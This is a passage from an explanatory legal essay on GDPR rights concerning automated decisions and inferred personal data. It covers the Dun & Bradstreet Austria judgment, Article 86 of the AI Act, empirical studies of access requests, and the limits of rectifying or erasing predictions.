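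The judgment goes further than Custers and Heijne on explaining individual decisions. People must be able to understand which of their data the controller used, so a standard description of the technology would not be enough. The controller must provide an explanation even if the system is complex. A company that uses a self-learning system it cannot explain therefore has a compliance problem, whereas Custers and Heijne had treated the difficulty of explaining such systems mainly as a complication.

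The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender requires 50 points, an applicant has 41, and each additional €100 of monthly income adds three points. The lender could tell her that she would have passed with €300 more a month, other things being equal. This explanation is easy to understand and does not reveal the whole formula. But she could not tell from it whether the formula was fair, or whether some other factor had lowered her score far more.

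Custers and Vrabec had argued that Article 15(1)(h) does not entitle people to see the actual profile or category in which a controller places them. The Court did not contradict this reading, but it said that CK could obtain her credit profile through the general right of access to personal data. If the profile differed from the score she had received, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

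Two of Custers and Heijne's other arguments remain untested. The Court's answer concerns only decisions within Article 22(1), so it does not support their argument that the duty also covers partly automated decisions. The Vienna court had not asked what controllers must say about the significance and consequences of the processing, and the Court only noted regulators' advice that this information should come with "real, tangible examples".

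The Court held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the competent data protection authority or court. That authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Custers and Vrabec had written a year earlier that this balancing was largely at the controller's discretion. They had also proposed that authorities act as trusted third parties where an explanation involves other people's data, which is similar to the Court's solution.

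The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. As in SCHUFA, it held that member states may not fix the outcome of balancing competing interests in advance. A Hungarian rule that always put trade secrets first would be open to the same objection, although the judgment does not mention Hungary.

The drawback of this procedure, as the Vienna court had warned, is that people who do not see the details themselves may be unable to check the explanation or challenge the decision effectively. The judgment also leaves unclear whether a company must contact the authority whenever it withholds something or only once the person complains. If a complaint is necessary, companies may still withhold information from people who do not complain. *The right to rectification and inferred personal data* (2024), which Custers wrote with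 Andreas Häuselmann, describes controllers treating inferred data as trade secrets and withholding them even when people request access.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people an explicit right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for recruitment and credit scoring. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

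Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated. It could therefore help applicants whose bank weighs their score against other evidence, the group that Custers and Heijne wanted Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR to protect. Article 86 also requires information about the part that automation played in the decision. Custers and Heijne considered reading "significance" in the GDPR this way but rejected it.

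Article 86 is narrower in other ways. It applies only to listed uses of AI, and a simple scoring formula written by people may not count as AI. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so Article 15(1)(h) remains the main basis for explanations of solely automated decisions.

Under the AI Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including the article that defines them, but did not propose a new date for Article 86. If the definition were postponed, companies could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and that people therefore cannot yet rely on Article 86.

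## What people obtain when they use their rights

Custers and Heijne also studied what controllers provide in practice when people ask about automated decisions. Between December 2020 and July 2021, they covered the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, where the GDPR also applies.

### The 30-country study

They wrote a survey of 14 questions on the right of access, algorithms, and trade secrets and other intellectual property. They answered about two-thirds of it themselves from legislation, case law and regulators' websites. They then sent every national data protection authority a blank copy, so that their answers would not influence the replies, and 21 authorities responded. To fill the remaining gaps, they interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations: two each in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and one in Ireland.

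Controllers had little guidance to follow. No country had guidance specifically on Article 15(1)(h), and only the Netherlands and Germany had case law on access to information about automated decisions.

The survey listed seven types of information and asked which ones controllers generally provide when they use automated decisions or "non-deterministic algorithms". It also asked which types were essential for the information to be meaningful. Sixteen authorities answered the second question, but only 10 to 12 answered each part of the first.

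| Type of information | Authorities saying controllers provide it | Authorities calling it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Login details for direct online access | 60% (6 of 10) | 44% |
| Data collected from the person | 100% (12 of 12) | 88% |
| Data obtained from other sources | 64% (7 of 11) | 81% |
| Inferred data | 67% (8 of 12) | 81% |
| Categories or profiles | 58% (7 of 12) | 88% |
| Description of the algorithm's workings | 30% (3 of 10) | 69% |
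| Code | 0% (0 of 10) | 6% |

The percentages are shares of authorities, not of access requests. Eight of 12 authorities said that controllers provide inferred data, but people do not necessarily receive it in two-thirds of cases.

The two columns are hard to compare because more authorities answered the question about what was essential. If the 12 that described practice for inferred data also said whether it was essential, and the other four all called it essential, then 9 of the 12 called it essential and 8 said that controllers provide it, a difference of one. The evidence of a difference is stronger for categories and profiles. On the same assumptions, 10 of the 12 called them essential and 7 said that controllers provide them.

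The law is a better standard than the authorities' opinions for judging what controllers disclose about how their algorithms work. Article 15(1)(h) requires controllers to provide information about the logic, but 7 of 10 authorities said that controllers do not generally describe how their algorithms work. Some of those controllers may have acted lawfully, since the question also covered algorithms that do not make solely automated decisions.

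In the survey, Custers and Heijne also listed four ways of presenting the significance and consequences of a decision, which they had devised themselves. One of eight authorities said that controllers list pros and cons, two of nine that they present scenarios, two of eight that they quantify the significance, and four of eight that they personalise the information. Twelve authorities skipped the question, many because they did not understand it or had no data.

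Custers and Heijne conclude that people rarely or never receive information on consequences. The low figures suggest that controllers tell people little, but the GDPR does not prescribe these formats, so some controllers may have complied in other ways. The 50% figure is also hard to reconcile with "never", because controllers can only personalise information they provide.

About half of the authorities kept statistics on complaints about access. Most complaints concerned late, missing or incomplete replies, and only two authorities mentioned a complaint about automated decisions. The Maltese complaint predated the GDPR. The Spanish one came from a man whom CaixaBank Payments had refused a credit card. He asked for access to his data, found the answer incomplete and complained in May 2020. The Spanish authority agreed with him because the company had neither told him that an automated system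 made the decision nor explained its logic. It ordered the company to give a complete answer.

The small number of complaints does not show that controllers comply, since many people may not know that software rejected them.

Ten authorities said that controllers invoke trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain about access. Four had not seen this, six had no information, and Liechtenstein had received no complaints. The survey did not ask how often it happened, but in Bulgaria it was rare. The French authority, CNIL, noted that controllers sometimes cite trade secrets without explaining how disclosure would infringe them.

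Custers and Heijne conclude that the right of access, particularly Article 15(1)(h), "does not function adequately in practice". Their tables support this conclusion better for information about the logic and consequences of automated decisions than for inferred data. They write that people mostly receive data they already know, but most of the authorities that answered said controllers do provide inferred data and profiles.

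The authorities are also only proxies for controllers. They seldom hear about a poor answer unless someone complains, so they may miss many failures. But the cases they do see are disputes, which may make controllers' practice look worse than it is. Custers and Heijne acknowledge both problems and did not use the survey to identify trends across the EU.

### Later studies of access requests

Other researchers have tested controllers by sending them requests. The closest test of Article 15(1)(h) is *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), for which customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden asked 26 insurance companies how they set premiums. The study found shortcomings and omissions in the replies.

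A systematic review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), gives more detail on a related Swedish study by Dexe and colleagues. They approached seven companies that together held 90 to 95% of the Swedish home insurance market. Three gave no information about the basic workings of the insurance, and another three delayed their replies without a legitimate reason. However, the review notes that the premiums may not have involved profiling or automated decisions, in which case Article 15(1)(h) did not oblige the insurers to explain the logic.

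In another study covered by the review, 56% of cases required reminders before the organisation sent a non-automated answer, and 13% required more than four. *Needle in the Haystack* (Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel, 2023) found that some websites still compiled the data by hand, which made people wait longer, and that a few sent no data at all.

Large online services disclose more, including some inferences. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, examined the data that two long-standing users received from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp, and compared replies from 2018 and 2023. LinkedIn disclosed details it had inferred, such as gender or date of birth. Amazon's shopping profiles for both users contained "female" and "shoes", although one user was a man.

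None of the seven services fully met the requirements that Pöhn and Gruschka checked. One reply from Amazon contained 15,906 files in 212 folders, with no main page to help the user find anything. In 2023 Amazon supplied 44 new files with data from 2018 or earlier, which suggests that its 2018 replies were incomplete. Pöhn and Gruschka did not assess explanations of automated decisions, so their study tests Custers and Heijne's findings on inferred data but not their findings on the logic behind such decisions.

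A much larger survey had more favourable results. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities cooperate, coordinated an investigation by 30 authorities. According to its *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025), 1,185 controllers replied to a questionnaire, and about two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance with the right of access as average to high. Ten authorities gave no rating because they found the results too varied or the replies too few.

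These ratings concern access in general and depend largely on what controllers reported about themselves. The authorities contacted nearly 13,900 controllers, and fewer than one in ten replied. About 74% of those that replied said they received ten or fewer requests in 2023. The EDPB suspects that some controllers do not recognise access requests.

The authorities still found problems similar to those in the 2022 paper. Some controllers referred people to a general privacy policy instead of answering their requests. Others refused access because the data were "irrelevant to the data subject", or relied on rules about commercial secrecy that do not apply to the right of access. The later evidence supports Custers and Heijne on vague and incomplete answers, but it does not show that the right of access generally fails.

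### Which rights apply to ascribed data

People who do learn of an inference may want to correct it, delete it or stop its use. Custers and Vrabec examined which GDPR rights extend to each of their four types of personal data. In their reading of the text, every right covers data that a controller has collected, whether directly or indirectly. Ascribed data have less protection:

| Right | Inferred data | Categories and profiles |
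|---|---|---|
| Information (Articles 12–14) | Ambiguous, possible under Article 14 | Partially |
| Access (Article 15) | Partially | Partially |
| Rectification (Article 16) | No | No |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes | No |
| Restriction of processing (Article 18) | Only through Article 18(1)(d) | Only through Article 18(1)(d) |
| Data portability (Article 20) | Likely no | No |
| Objection and automated decisions (Articles 21–22) | Yes | Yes |

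The entries for access partly reflect older rulings of the Court of Justice. The Court held in *YS* (2014) that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data, but in *Nowak* (2017) it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data. One could conclude that people may see inferences about themselves but not the model that produced them. Custers and Vrabec doubt that these rulings settle the matter, as neither concerned algorithms. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the entry "partially" is probably too cautious for a credit profile that a company has applied to someone.

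The right to data portability covers only data that a person has "provided" to a controller. An energy company's customer can therefore transfer their smart-meter readings but not the company's analysis of them. Airbnb ratings are a borderline case, and if they were portable, a host could take them to a competitor. The word "provided" also makes it doubtful that people can transfer data a company bought from a broker, although Custers and Vrabec's table includes all indirectly obtained data.

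Two entries in the table are stricter than the reasoning in the paper. For ascribed data, the table gives only one route to restriction, Article 18(1)(d), which lets people restrict processing while a controller considers their objection. The paper's reasoning also allows restriction where the processing is unlawful or the controller no longer needs the data. The table also excludes categories and profiles from erasure. That is correct for a profile that nobody has applied to a person, but Article 17 has no exception for a label such as "high-risk" once a bank has attached it to a customer.

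The right to object covers all four types but is absolute only for direct marketing. Otherwise, people can object only if the controller relies on the public interest or its own legitimate interests, and the controller may continue processing their data if it has compelling reasons.

### Correcting a prediction

Rectification works well for facts. The man whose Amazon profile contained "female" can tell the company that this is wrong. In a harder example from Custers and Vrabec, a controller calculates that a woman has a 75% probability of developing cancer in the next five years. She cannot show that the figure is wrong when she receives it, or even five years later.

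If she develops cancer, her risk may have been 75%, but it may also have been 30% or 95%. If she stays healthy, the controller's figure of 75% may still have been right, because one in four people with that risk stay healthy. If her true risk was only 25%, her chance of staying healthy was 75%, three times as high as under the controller's figure. Her good health is therefore some evidence against the prediction, but far from proof.

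Results from a large group would provide a better test. If the controller had given 1,000 people the same figure and only 400 developed cancer, instead of the expected 750 or so, its predictions would clearly be unreliable. But the woman does not have those results, and the GDPR does not entitle her to other people's medical data.

Custers and Vrabec conclude that people cannot effectively use the right to rectification against inferred data and profiles. This goes too far, because some errors are easy to identify. If the controller recorded the woman as a smoker and she has never smoked, she can have the record corrected. She can then argue that the 75% is inaccurate by the controller's own method. In *Nowak* the Court likewise accepted that exam answers could be inaccurate personal data if someone had mixed up the scripts.

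Custers and Vrabec mention an American case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, in which a mistaken match with a government list labelled a man a terrorist. He found out only when he tried to buy a car. Checking his identity could prove the label false. The prediction about the woman is much harder to challenge if the controller used the right data and made no mistake in the calculation.

A controller may also dispute what people say about themselves. Suppose software infers someone's taste in music with 95% accuracy, and she says the result is wrong. The controller can reply that its method is statistically sound, and Custers and Vrabec find it unclear who prevails. The answer may depend on whether the controller has stored the inference as a fact or as a probability.

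They consider keeping both views in the database, but Article 16 provides for a supplementary statement only where data are incomplete. Companies also tend to store such statements separately, so their software ignores them in later analyses.

### Erasing data that a controller can infer again

Custers and Vrabec suggest that erasure may help more than rectification when nobody can verify the data. The woman would not have to prove that the 75% was wrong, but she would still need a ground for erasure, such as withdrawing her consent.

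But if the controller deletes the predicted figure and keeps her age, family history and test results, its software will produce the same figure the next time it runs. Custers and Vrabec accept that this may be unlawful, but note that automated tools may keep doing it anyway. They compare this to a municipality that deletes a record by hand and receives it again the next night from a central government database. For the erasure to last, the controller would also have to delete the data behind the prediction or mark her record so that the software skips it.

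Controllers can also resist the erasure request. They may argue that they have a stronger interest in an inference than the person does, because their own model produced it. If they have already shared the inference, they only have to inform the recipients of the erasure, unless that would take disproportionate effort.

Erasing one person's data also hardly changes a model trained on thousands of people. A large group would have to request erasure together, which Custers and Vrabec consider highly unlikely. According to CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*, 32 authorities found recurring problems even with ordinary erasure requests in a 2025 investigation involving 764 controllers.

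### Proposed remedies

Custers and Vrabec divide data processing into four stages: input, analysis, results and decisions. If the rights are interpreted narrowly, most apply only to the input, so people learn little that they did not already know. Custers and Vrabec recommend instead interpreting the rights according to their purpose, which is to give people control over their data. They also reject the objection that retrieving inferences is too much work, because a company that can retrieve them to make decisions can also do so to answer requests.

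The argument is convincing for the right of access, where the wording is fairly open. It is weaker for the right to portability, because the word "provided" excludes most inferences, whatever the right's purpose. A broader reading of Article 16 would not help the woman with the cancer prediction, since she would still have no evidence that the figure was wrong.

Custers and Vrabec want data protection authorities to check inferences that involve other people's data. They say that an authority that finds an error cannot currently request rectification on a person's behalf, and they propose amending the GDPR to allow this with the person's consent. Their account understates the authorities' powers, because Article 58(2)(g) already lets authorities order controllers to correct or erase data. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the Budapest district of Újpest, that authorities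 can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested it.

Custers and Heijne propose that controllers say what they are withholding and why, an approach they call "comply-or-explain". The reasons should be detailed enough to show why disclosure would be a problem, so a bank could no longer just write "trade secret". It might instead say that it is withholding the weights in its scoring formula because a competitor could use them to copy the formula. The applicant would then know what to ask the authority to examine.

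Custers and Heijne acknowledge that people arguably have these rights already. Under Article 12(4), a controller that does not act on a request must give reasons, and CNIL told Custers and Heijne that controllers must justify a refusal. Part of the problem is that controllers ignore this duty. In the EDPB investigation, two authorities found controllers that withheld data to protect other people's rights and did not tell the person who made the request. The name "comply or explain" could also mislead controllers, since giving a reason does not release them from a duty to disclose.

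They also recommend tailoring answers to the person and the request, so that controllers disclose as much as possible without revealing trade secrets or other people's data. The EDPB recommends something similar. Tailored answers take more work than a standard text, but people may not be able to tell which parts of a standard text apply to them.

Custers and Heijne want answers in plain language too. They cite Article 12(7), which covers standardised icons, but the duty to use plain language is in Article 12(1). As a first step, they suggest asking controllers whether they understand the information provided, though they presumably mean asking the people who receive it. Such feedback would be useful because more detail can make an explanation worse. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) describes research published by the UK's Financial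 Conduct Authority on explaining AI's role in credit decisions. Participants who received more information about how the algorithm worked internally showed worse judgement on average.

They also recommend more guidance and stronger enforcement. They suspect that some controllers say little about consequences because they have not properly assessed them, even though the GDPR often requires an impact assessment. Guidance could help those controllers, while fines may be necessary for controllers that know the rules and ignore them. The maximum fine for violating people's data protection rights is €20 million or, for companies, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Actual fines can be much smaller. The EDPB cites a Croatian bank fined €146,667 for refusing to give someone a copy of their data.
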